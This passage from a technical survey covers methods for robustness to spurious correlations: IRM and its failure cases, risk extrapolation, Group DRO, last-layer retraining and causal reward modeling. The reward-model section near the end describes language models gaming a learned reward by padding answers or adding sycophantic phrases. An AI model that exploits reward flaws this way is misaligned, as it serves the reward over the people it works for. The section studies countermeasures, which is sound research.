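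1. For every set S of variables, test whether Y ⊥ E | X_S. In a linear model, this means regressing Y on X_S and checking that the coefficients and the spread of the errors match across environments.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the variables that belong to all the sets kept.

A small example shows why step 3 is necessary. Let X₁ cause Y and Y cause X₂, with Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise. Both noise terms have variance 1, and X₁ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The empty set fails because the variance of Y changes from 2 to 5. X₂ alone fails because its coefficient changes from 0.67 to 0.83. X₁ alone passes, and so does the set of X₁ and X₂, since the best prediction from both is (X₁ + X₂)/2 in either environment. X₁, the true cause, is the only variable in both passing sets.

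The guarantee holds because the set of direct causes should itself pass the test. The procedure reports only variables that appear in every passing set, so if the true set passes, every reported variable is a direct cause. If the test wrongly rejects a true set at most 5% of the time, this holds with probability at least 95%. The procedure can miss causes, however. With a single environment, even the empty set passes, so it reports nothing.

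With only twenty variables, the method already has about a million subsets to test. It also requires variables that could plausibly be causes, which single pixels are not.

### From measured variables to learned features

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the search over subsets with a learned representation φ and a classifier w on top of it:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ) over φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on φ has a lower loss than w.

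This is a bi-level problem, because each constraint contains its own optimization. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the average label given the features. For each feature value, the constraint therefore requires E[Y | φ(X)] to be the same in every training environment where that value occurs. For a binary label, this average is a probability, so the condition is Y ⊥ E | φ(X). For a numerical label, the condition is weaker than this independence, because the spread of Y around its average may differ between environments.

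The difference matters in an example from the paper. X₁ again causes Y, which causes X₂, but the variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction rejects even X₁, because the errors in predicting Y from X₁ are more spread out in the second environment. IRM accepts X₁, because its coefficient is 1 in both environments. Regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so ERM relies mostly on X₂, an effect of Y. Interventions on X₂ can therefore make ERM's error arbitrarily large.

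Nobody can solve the bi-level problem directly for a deep network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1:

1. Replace each constraint with a penalty, weighted by λ, for how far w is from optimal in that environment.
2. Measure this with the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The distance between w and the environment's best classifier seems more natural, but it behaves badly. If φ shrinks a spurious feature by a factor c, the best classifier enlarges it by 1/c, so the distance explodes as c approaches zero and then drops to zero at c = 0.
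3. Fix w at the number 1 and let φ be the whole network. Nothing is lost in the linear case, since doubling φ and halving w gives the same predictions.

The resulting objective is

minimize over φ: Σₑ { Rᵉ(φ) + λ · |∇_w Rᵉ(w · φ)|² }, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The penalty is zero when slightly scaling all of the network's outputs up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

### Colored MNIST

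Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green digits that Ilse and colleagues later used to test augmentation. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 get the other, and a random 25% of the labels are then flipped. The colour matches the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

Shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour 85% on average, so a classifier trained with ERM relies on colour when the two conflict. Minimizing the error in the worse training environment would not help, because colour still predicts the label 80% of the time in that environment. An invariant predictor can reach at most 75% accuracy, since it can't use colour and the label flips are random.

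The penalty's effect is easiest to calculate in a simplified setting from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), which reduces each image to two clues, shape and colour. The clues and the label are each +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. If the network outputs c times the colour, the gradient is c² − cm, where m is the average product of colour and label. This average is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so only c = 0 makes the gradient zero in both. For shape, m is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 also makes the gradient zero in both.

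The weight λ has to be large for this to matter. With c = 0.7, the colour predictor's squared gradients are only 0.0049 in each environment. Its two losses add up to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for shape, so shape has the lower objective only if λ exceeds about 24.

On the images themselves, Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
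| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 recovered most of the accuracy that ERM lost. But Kamath and colleagues point out that the settings of the network that reached 66.9% were chosen partly by its test accuracy, whereas the settings for ERM were arbitrary. When they ran both methods with random settings and a squared-error loss, IRMv1 still did much better than ERM on the test environment. However, choosing the run with the best training objective would have given a network with a higher test loss than one that always outputs zero.

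### Non-invariant predictors with no penalty

IRMv1 checks only whether the outputs have the right overall scale in each environment, and a predictor can pass that check while using colour. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which shape is right 90% of the time and colour 80% and 75% in the two training environments. The test environment reverses colour, so that it is right 10% of the time. They calculate the optimal predictors exactly, with unlimited data:

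| Objective | Output when the clues agree | Output when they conflict | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ±0.94 | ±0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact | ±0.80 | ±0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | ±0.96 | ±0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The IRMv1 predictor relies more on colour than ERM does. It is slightly overconfident when the clues agree and underconfident when they conflict. In the first environment, for example, the correct outputs would be 0.95 when the clues agree and 0.38 when they conflict. The two errors cancel in the gradient, so the penalty is zero. The exact version of IRM rules out this predictor because a classifier that could adjust the two cases separately would improve on its outputs in each environment.

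Adding more environments doesn't solve this problem. The gradient changes linearly with the reliability of colour, so a predictor with zero gradient at two reliabilities has zero gradient at all of them. The damage is limited in this example because all three predictors follow shape when the clues conflict, so they make the same yes-or-no predictions. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, but it was more clearly worse when the architecture processed shape and colour separately.

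With finite data, sampling error can also rule out the invariant predictor. If shape predicts the label correctly exactly 75% of the time in each of three environments, this predictor satisfies the constraint. But if sampling shifts these figures to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, with similar small changes for colour, the only remaining solution is to output zero for every image. The weight λ must therefore be large enough to outweigh the benefit of using colour, but small enough to tolerate these sampling differences. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

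### How many environments IRM needs

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model with any number of spurious features and environments in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Core features are Gaussian with the same class averages in every environment, while the class averages of the d spurious features vary by environment. For linear representations, they prove that the exact version of IRM recovers the best core-only predictor if there are more than d environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d or fewer environments, its optimum uses spurious features.

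The construction combines spurious features whose variations cancel. Suppose greenness and brightness both have variance 1. For cows, they average 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, they average the negatives of these values. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both environments. The sum therefore satisfies the constraint, and adding it to the core features lowers the training loss. A third environment in which both features average 1 for cows would reveal that the sum is also unstable, because it would average 2 there.

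Each new environment rules out about one such combination. Photographs may well have hundreds of spurious features, but few datasets have hundreds of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that IRM succeeds in a linear model with enough sufficiently varied environments, but their theorem did not cover fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can fail severely in that case. Some predictors satisfy the constraint using spurious features alone, and can make fewer training errors than the best predictor that uses only core features.

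For non-linear representations, they construct a predictor that behaves differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs:

1. Draw a ball around each class average of the spurious features in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's data.
2. Inside the balls, use only the core features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, as ERM does.

With 100 spurious features of variance 1, balls of radius 14 leave out fewer than four training examples in a million, so the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. In a new environment whose averages are far enough from those of the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor is effectively ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

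This proof shows only that such a contrived predictor exists, and ordinary training may never find it. But it does rule out any guarantee based only on a small penalty, unless the training environments roughly cover the test environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM should do about as well when they do.

### Label proportions and rebalancing

Colored MNIST does not test another condition for IRM's success, because its labels are balanced in every environment. Wang and Veitch classify the dataset as anti-causal, meaning that the label causes both shape and colour. They keep these two clues but vary the label proportions. In four training environments, the negative label makes up 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% of the data, while shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour between 80% and 95%. In the test environment, the labels are balanced and colour is correct 10% of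 the time.

IRMv1 no longer discards colour. Its reported outputs imply a test accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 75% for shape alone. The changing label proportions make shape violate Y ⊥ E | φ too, as in the example where the share of cows rose from 50% to 90%. The constraint therefore excludes shape, which it was supposed to keep.

The fix is to weight each example by P₀(Y)/Pₑ(Y), where P₀ is a fixed reference distribution, such as equal class proportions. With these weights, the predictor depends almost entirely on shape and reaches 75% accuracy. Wang and Veitch observe that researchers using IRM often rebalance classes without documenting it, as if the rebalancing were a harmless technicality.

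Rebalancing can also destroy an invariance. In a second experiment, shape causes the label, and the label proportions vary across environments because the mix of shapes varies. Here ordinary IRMv1 finds the correct predictor, while the rebalanced version outputs zero for every input. Before rebalancing, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Afterwards, it agrees 61% of the time in two environments and 72% in the other two, so the relation is no longer invariant.

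On the original Colored MNIST dataset, both versions of IRM give the same predictor, because balanced labels are consistent with either causal direction. IRM's success there therefore doesn't show whether to rebalance. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods enforcing φ ⊥ E | Y could in principle solve Colored MNIST equally well.

### Risk extrapolation

One response to these problems is to compare the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose V-REx, which minimizes

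Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ · Var(Rᵉ(f)),

where the variance is over the training environments. The idea is that differences between training environments indicate the direction of future shifts, which may be larger. A predictor that follows colour is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. Extending that line to an environment where colour is right only 10% of the time gives an error of 90%. If the losses are equal, the line is flat.

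V-REx avoids the failure that Kamath and colleagues constructed for IRMv1. IRMv1's predictor had training losses of 0.15 and 0.17, while the shape-only predictor had a loss of 0.18 in both environments, so a large enough variance penalty favors the shape-only predictor. V-REx can also help in a second case of theirs, where even the exact version of IRM chooses badly. Two predictors both satisfy Y ⊥ E | φ, but one has a loss of 0.47 in every environment and the other's loss varies from about 0.455 to 0.50. If all the training environments come from the low-loss end of that range, IRM picks the second predictor, whereas V-REx penalizes it for any variation in its training losses.

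V-REx also offers some protection against covariate shift. When P(Y | X) is the same in every environment, φ(X) = X satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM has no advantage over ERM. V-REx still discourages a network from fitting one environment well while fitting another poorly. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx outperformed IRM on versions of Colored MNIST with covariate shift and on simulated robotics tasks.

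V-REx has a disadvantage when some environments are harder than others. In Arjovsky's example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the causal predictor's squared errors are also 10 and 20. V-REx penalizes this difference, although no better use of X₁ could remove it. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make predictions equally bad in every environment, and that IRM has the advantage when noise levels differ.

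They prove that equal losses can identify causal structure under suitable conditions, but Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, considered the theory behind the variance penalty inadequate and proposed penalizing the square root of the variance instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes another way to equalize losses, which is to minimize a high quantile of the loss across environments. As the quantile approaches the maximum, the solution approaches the equal-loss predictor with the lowest loss, if one exists. These methods still need enough environments, because Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to V-REx and similar objectives.

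### When the core features determine the label

Colored MNIST is also unusual in its label noise. A quarter of the labels are flipped before the digits are coloured, so colour carries information about the label that shape lacks. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that most datasets labelled by people lack this property, since an annotator can recognise a cow without using the grass around it. Earlier work found that IRM did no better than ERM on a variant of Colored MNIST where colour gives no information about the label beyond what shape provides.

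IRM can fail in a simple example with two features that are always 0 or 1 in training. The first determines the label exactly, and the second usually agrees with it. A linear classifier with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75 makes no errors in any training environment, so it is optimal in all of them and satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss is the error rate. If the second feature takes the value 10 in a new environment, the classifier gives the same answer regardless of the first feature. Even infinitely many training environments would not reveal this problem if both features were always 0 or 1.

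Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation carries. In this example, the weighted sum takes four values and the first feature takes two. If the features agree 90% of the time, the sum carries about 1.47 bits and the first feature 1 bit, but both give the same accuracy, so the bottleneck selects the first feature. Ahuja and colleagues prove that invariant risk minimization with the bottleneck works for linear classification whether or not the core features determine the label, under assumptions about which feature values occur in training.

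One of those assumptions, that core features take the same range of values in every environment, is unavoidable. If every training animal has either a very cow-like or a very camel-like shape, many boundaries separate the two groups perfectly, and the data don't determine which is right for the shapes in between. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee good predictions for such new shapes. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, which is why IRM's original guarantee did not need the assumption.

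### Recent results

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work, describes IRM in large networks as "one bias among many" and notes that a spurious feature looks invariant if the training environments don't vary it. For example, if cows stand on grass equally often in both training countries, IRM does not penalize a classifier for relying on the grass.

Requiring a shared optimum also helps only if the optimum depends on P(Y | φ). *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adds an IRM-style constraint to an objective that arranges each class's features in a separate subspace. The paper proves that a representation with only a spurious feature can satisfy this constraint exactly. A classifier trained on that representation can then be wrong on almost every example once the correlation reverses, even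 though a perfectly reliable feature was available. The result applies to the paper's objective, not to IRM, whose constraint would reject the spurious feature if its reliability varied between training environments.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives two reasons why ERM often outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually don't identify the invariant features, and even the correct invariant features may predict poorly in the deployment environment. In the paper's skin-cancer example, a model restricted to the causes of the disease is safe but ignores symptoms. Adding a symptom improves the prediction if its relation to the disease is the same in the new population, but can be harmful if it isn't.

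In linear regression, a few labelled examples from the new population can settle the choice among M candidate models only if the best candidate beats the others by a margin of order log(M)/n in expected squared error, where n is the number of labelled examples. Below that margin, no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new population differs a lot from the old one. When the shift is small, the candidates perform almost equally well, and a few labelled examples can't tell them apart.

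## Methods that are told the spurious attribute

Invariant risk minimization has to infer which features are spurious from differences between environments. But researchers often already suspect a particular attribute Z, such as the background of a photograph or the length of an answer, and can label it for every training example. They then need only one environment, provided that Z varies within it.

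### Which independence to enforce

A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if setting Z to another value would never change its output. Nobody can check this without seeing both versions of an input, but Veitch and colleagues derive from it an independence that ordinary data can refute. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that Z doesn't influence, such as the animal's shape when Z is the landscape. If that part is independent of Z, the predictor's output must be too. The independence depends on how the data arose:

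- If the label causes the input, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Shape and landscape are associated only because both are associated with the species, so among cows alone they are independent.
- If the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links Y and Z, f(X) ⊥ Z. Suppose Y is whether readers find a product review helpful and Z is the review's sentiment. People who review books may be more upbeat, and people who read about books may vote more generously. How well a review is argued is then unrelated to its sentiment overall. Among equally helpful reviews the two are related, because a poorly argued one probably owes its votes to being about a book.
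- If the input causes the label and the association comes from how people selected the sample, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. A dataset might include only reviews that are positive or helpful. Its negative reviews are then all helpful, and so better argued on average, but among helpful reviews sentiment and argument are unrelated. This case also requires a "purely spurious" association, meaning that the parts of the text that sentiment influences add no information about the label once sentiment and the rest of the text are known.

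When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, fairness researchers call f(X) ⊥ Z demographic parity and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y equalized odds. Both conditions resemble the earlier ones on the environment E, but Z and E are different variables. For example, Z could be a review's sentiment and E the website it came from, where every website has both positive and negative reviews.

Enforcing the wrong independence condition can make a network depend on the spurious attribute. In the first environment of the earlier example, where grass appears behind 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels, a classifier that uses only shape predicts "cow" for 74% of the pictures with grass and 26% of those with sand, so it violates f(X) ⊥ Z. Among cows, it predicts "cow" 80% of the time on either landscape. A penalty for violating f(X) ⊥ Z would push a network to lower its score for "cow" whenever it detects grass, until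 its average scores on grass and sand match.

### A kernel penalty and its effects on text classifiers

To enforce an independence, Veitch and colleagues penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the network's outputs for different values of Z. For two groups of outputs, a and b, its square is

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)],

where the kernel k measures how similar two outputs are. The result is zero if outputs from different groups are as similar, on average, as outputs from the same group. The marginal penalty, for f(X) ⊥ Z, compares all examples with Z = 0 to all those with Z = 1. The conditional penalty, for f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, makes this comparison separately for each label and adds the results. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty.

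They tested both penalties on BERT, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, Z was a coin flip that decided which meaningless suffix they attached to common words such as "the". They then selected reviews so that the suffix was associated with the star rating, which the model had to predict. Swapping the suffix gives an exact counterfactual. The rating causes the words of a review, so the conditional penalty is the right one. With the conditional penalty, 1.4% of predictions changed when the suffix was swapped, with little loss of accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the best result was 2.8%, and strong penalties reduced accuracy.

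For a more natural attribute, they used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment and made two tasks, a causal one of predicting whether readers found a review helpful and an anti-causal one of predicting whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. They then tested the models on reviews with positive and negative adjectives swapped. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive, possibly because the model had learned to compensate for sentiment, like the network that lowers its score for cows on grass.

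The matching penalty also helped under distribution shift. In training, the label agreed with the sentiment 30% of the time. On data where they agreed 80% of the time, the unpenalized model for helpfulness did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty were much more stable, though somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. The researchers created the association between sentiment and helpfulness by requiring more votes for a review of one sentiment to count as helpful than for a review of the other, so it may be simpler than a natural one.

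A theorem supports this result. Suppose that only the association between Y and Z changes, while the causal graph and the label proportions stay the same. In the anti-causal case, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is then also the best such predictor on the new data. The causal cases need extra assumptions. A predictor that isn't invariant can still be better everywhere. For example, if a word appears only in positive reviews of comedies, any review containing it is positive, however common comedies are. But a predictor that is invariant to genre can't use the word, because the reviewer wouldn't have written it about a horror film.

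The independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, as with the earlier classifier that combined landscape with the direction an animal faces. Even when it holds, it can be misleading if the training data lack some values of Z, or if the causal graph omits a common cause of Z and the input.

### Group DRO

Other methods use the labels of Z without imposing any independence. They divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, such as cows on sand. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the loss of whichever group is worst off:

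minimize over f: max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss on the worst group. If new data contain the same groups in other proportions, the average loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Unlike the theorem of Veitch and colleagues, this bound covers changes in label proportions, such as a rise in the share of cows from 50% to 90%.

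In the example above, a classifier that follows the landscape is right 90% of the time on average but never right about cows on sand. One that follows shape is right 80% of the time in every group, so Group DRO selects it. For a yes-or-no answer, equal accuracy on both landscapes within each species is equivalent to f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, but Group DRO doesn't require this equality. If cows on sand are harder to recognize, the network may do better on the other groups by any means, including using the landscape.

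Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds benchmark to test this. Its 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. They trained a ResNet-50 in three ways, with these accuracies on test images:

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
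| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard training, both networks classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to their minimum, so a network that meets one objective also meets the other. Group DRO still did better on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group.

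A strong penalty on the weights or early stopping keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly, so it misclassifies some images, and the training method affects which ones. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst group's training images was only 35.7% for ERM but 97.5% for Group DRO. With early stopping on CelebA, accuracy on the worst group's test images was 25.0% for ERM and 88.3% for Group DRO.

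Small groups remain harder to learn. With the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant to tune. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

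### Balancing the groups

A simpler remedy is to make the groups equally common. The background then no longer predicts the type of bird, so ordinary training is much less likely to produce a network that relies on it. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of doing this. Reweighting draws images from small groups more often. Subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the data.

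Subsampling and reweighting worked about as well as Group DRO on three of four benchmarks. The exception was MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, and where negation words are the spurious attribute. On MultiNLI's worst group, Group DRO reached 78.0% accuracy and reweighting reached 69.6%. Subsampling trained about seven times faster than Group DRO.

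Group labels mattered most for choosing hyperparameters and when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by worst-group accuracy on validation data, ERM averaged 73.5% on the worst groups of the four benchmarks and Group DRO averaged 80.5%. When they used average accuracy instead, the scores fell by 15.6 and 14.9 points, respectively. ERM tuned with group labels therefore beat Group DRO tuned without them.

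### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, change even less of the training. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the data with ERM, without using group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the features φ(X) fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

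On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The three groups of researchers report the following worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds:

| Method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.0% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| Reweighted groups | – | 87.6% | – |
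| Subsampled groups | – | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| Retrained last layer | – | – | 92.9% |

The result for ERM varies by 25 points depending on how researchers tuned it, far more than the methods designed to improve robustness differ from each other. Retraining the last layer was best on Waterbirds, but Group DRO was slightly better on CelebA (88.9% compared with 88.3%) and three points better on MultiNLI.

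The new last layer can use only features that ordinary training has already produced, so its success implies that the network had learned to recognize the birds and that its reliance on backgrounds came mostly from the weights of the original last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained on the usual Waterbirds data. Even for a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

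These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may have had good bird features before they saw Waterbirds. The researchers found much the same without this advantage. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a coat or a dress, with the garment as the label. When each digit always appeared with the same garment in training, the network got every mismatched test image in its worst group wrong, but a new last layer could still recognize the garments with high accuracy. When cars and trucks replaced the garments, a new last layer could not recognize the vehicles accurately unless at least a few training images paired a digit with the other vehicle. The representation can therefore lack a feature that is much harder to learn than the spurious one.

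Reliance on texture also seems to lie in layers before the last one. On images where shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on ImageNet pictures without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

If most of the problem lies in the last layer, training the whole network for robustness should do little to improve its features. Consistent with this, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer on balanced data and found that features from ERM were highly competitive with those from methods such as Group DRO. They also found that the choice of architecture and pretraining had a large effect.

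It is less certain that retraining the last layer ends a network's reliance on spurious features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, where the spurious attribute is a patch visible in some of them. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell a lot. The paper questions whether a better worst-group score means the unwanted features are gone. A network can improve its worst group by shifting errors to another group.

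### Reward models for language models

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model r learns to predict their choice:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ( r(answer 1) − r(answer 2) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The language model then learns to write answers that earn a high reward. If people preferred longer answers in the comparisons, the reward model may give weight to length itself, and the language model can raise its reward by padding its answers, which is a form of reward hacking. Training also causes a distribution shift, because the reward model must now score answers unlike the ones it was trained on.

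*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the problem with a hidden variable that affects both the quality and the length of answers, while preference depends on quality alone. An ordinary reward model gives length some weight. Double machine learning, which here removes from both quality and preference the variation that length can predict, reduces that weight to about zero. Real answers, however, are sometimes longer because they are more complete. Rewards for completeness would then correlate with length, so requiring independence from length would penalize them too. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their penalties, which discard more than they should if a common cause links Z to the part of the input that Z doesn't influence.

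Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the MMD penalty to reward models. When the spurious attribute is length, they sort answers into bins by length and penalize differences in reward between the bins. They derive the marginal condition f ⊥ Z from a causal graph, but also try a conditional version that treats chosen and rejected answers separately.

They tested both versions on sycophantic phrasing with Llama-3 8B. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

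The way they built the data may explain the difference. Correct answers contain the phrase more often than wrong ones, so a reward based purely on correctness is associated with the phrase overall, but not within the chosen answers or within the rejected ones. The conditional penalty therefore permits the reward they wanted, unlike the marginal penalty. Because the user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, the test measures only a habit of phrasing, not a willingness to agree with false claims.

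The conditional penalty was not always better than the marginal one. On film reviews in which positive sentiment was correlated with mentions of music, accuracy on reviews that mentioned music was 74.0% with the ordinary reward model, 88.4% with the marginal penalty and 55.7% with the conditional penalty. The conditional penalty gave the lowest measured bias, but a classifier that is close to guessing can't show much bias.

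### Reward models that aren't told the attribute

Developers can't list every attribute that a language model might exploit. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose CausalRM, which needs no labels for Z. It splits the features of an answer into two sets and computes the reward from only one of them. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other set, while gradient reversal trains the features to make those predictions fail. Another penalty limits how much information the set used for the reward carries.

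They compared it with two methods that are given the attribute, the MMD penalty and ODIN. ODIN, an earlier method, learns separate scores for quality and length and keeps only the quality score. The table shows how often each reward model scored the better of two answers higher. For the last column, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" mostly to chosen answers in the training data, and equally often to chosen and rejected answers in the test data.

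| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar datasets | Mathematics, new datasets | Dialogue with added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% |

CausalRM's rewards also varied least with length. The standard deviation of the average reward across length bins was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. CausalRM still responded to content. When the researchers changed only a solution's final answer from correct to wrong, CausalRM lowered its reward 86% of the time and the ordinary model 65% of the time.

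It is less clear why the method works. Gradient reversal strips the unused features of whatever predicts preferences. If length predicts preferences in the training data, this should push length out of the unused features, and perhaps into the features that determine the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that their approach can identify the true causes of the reward, but the proof assumes several environments and features that are independent of the environment, while the training loss includes no environments. Gradient reversal does help in practice, since removing it raised the sensitivity to length from 0.03 to 0.13.

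Crome, from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, changes the training data instead. A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to each question needs, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To discourage reliance on everything else, Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is now relevant, so differences in length or style should not affect the reward. For a tie, the loss is

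−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. It is lowest when Δ = 0.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome ranked 87.8% of answer pairs in RewardBench correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Most of its lead over RRM came from safety (87.1% versus 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% versus 87.3%). It also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave the meaning unchanged, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Crome had not trained on any of these. But with a reward model that scores each answer separately, Crome did three points worse than RRM on the hardest chat questions.

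Part of the improvement could come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that writes the new answers. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote them instead, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench, still above RRM. Training without tied pairs gave worse results on both benchmarks. In principle, a reward model could fit the tied pairs by first checking whether an answer is relevant and ignoring style only when it isn't. The results on reworded answers suggest that the trained model also ignores style, at least partly, in relevant answers.

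## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training in controlled comparisons?

As the ERM results on Waterbirds showed, tuning can matter more than the choice of method. If researchers tune their own method carefully but copy the baseline's score from an older paper, they may report an improvement that comes only from the tuning. Several groups have avoided this by giving every method the same network, number of tuning runs and rule for choosing the final model.

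### DomainBed and the choice of a final model

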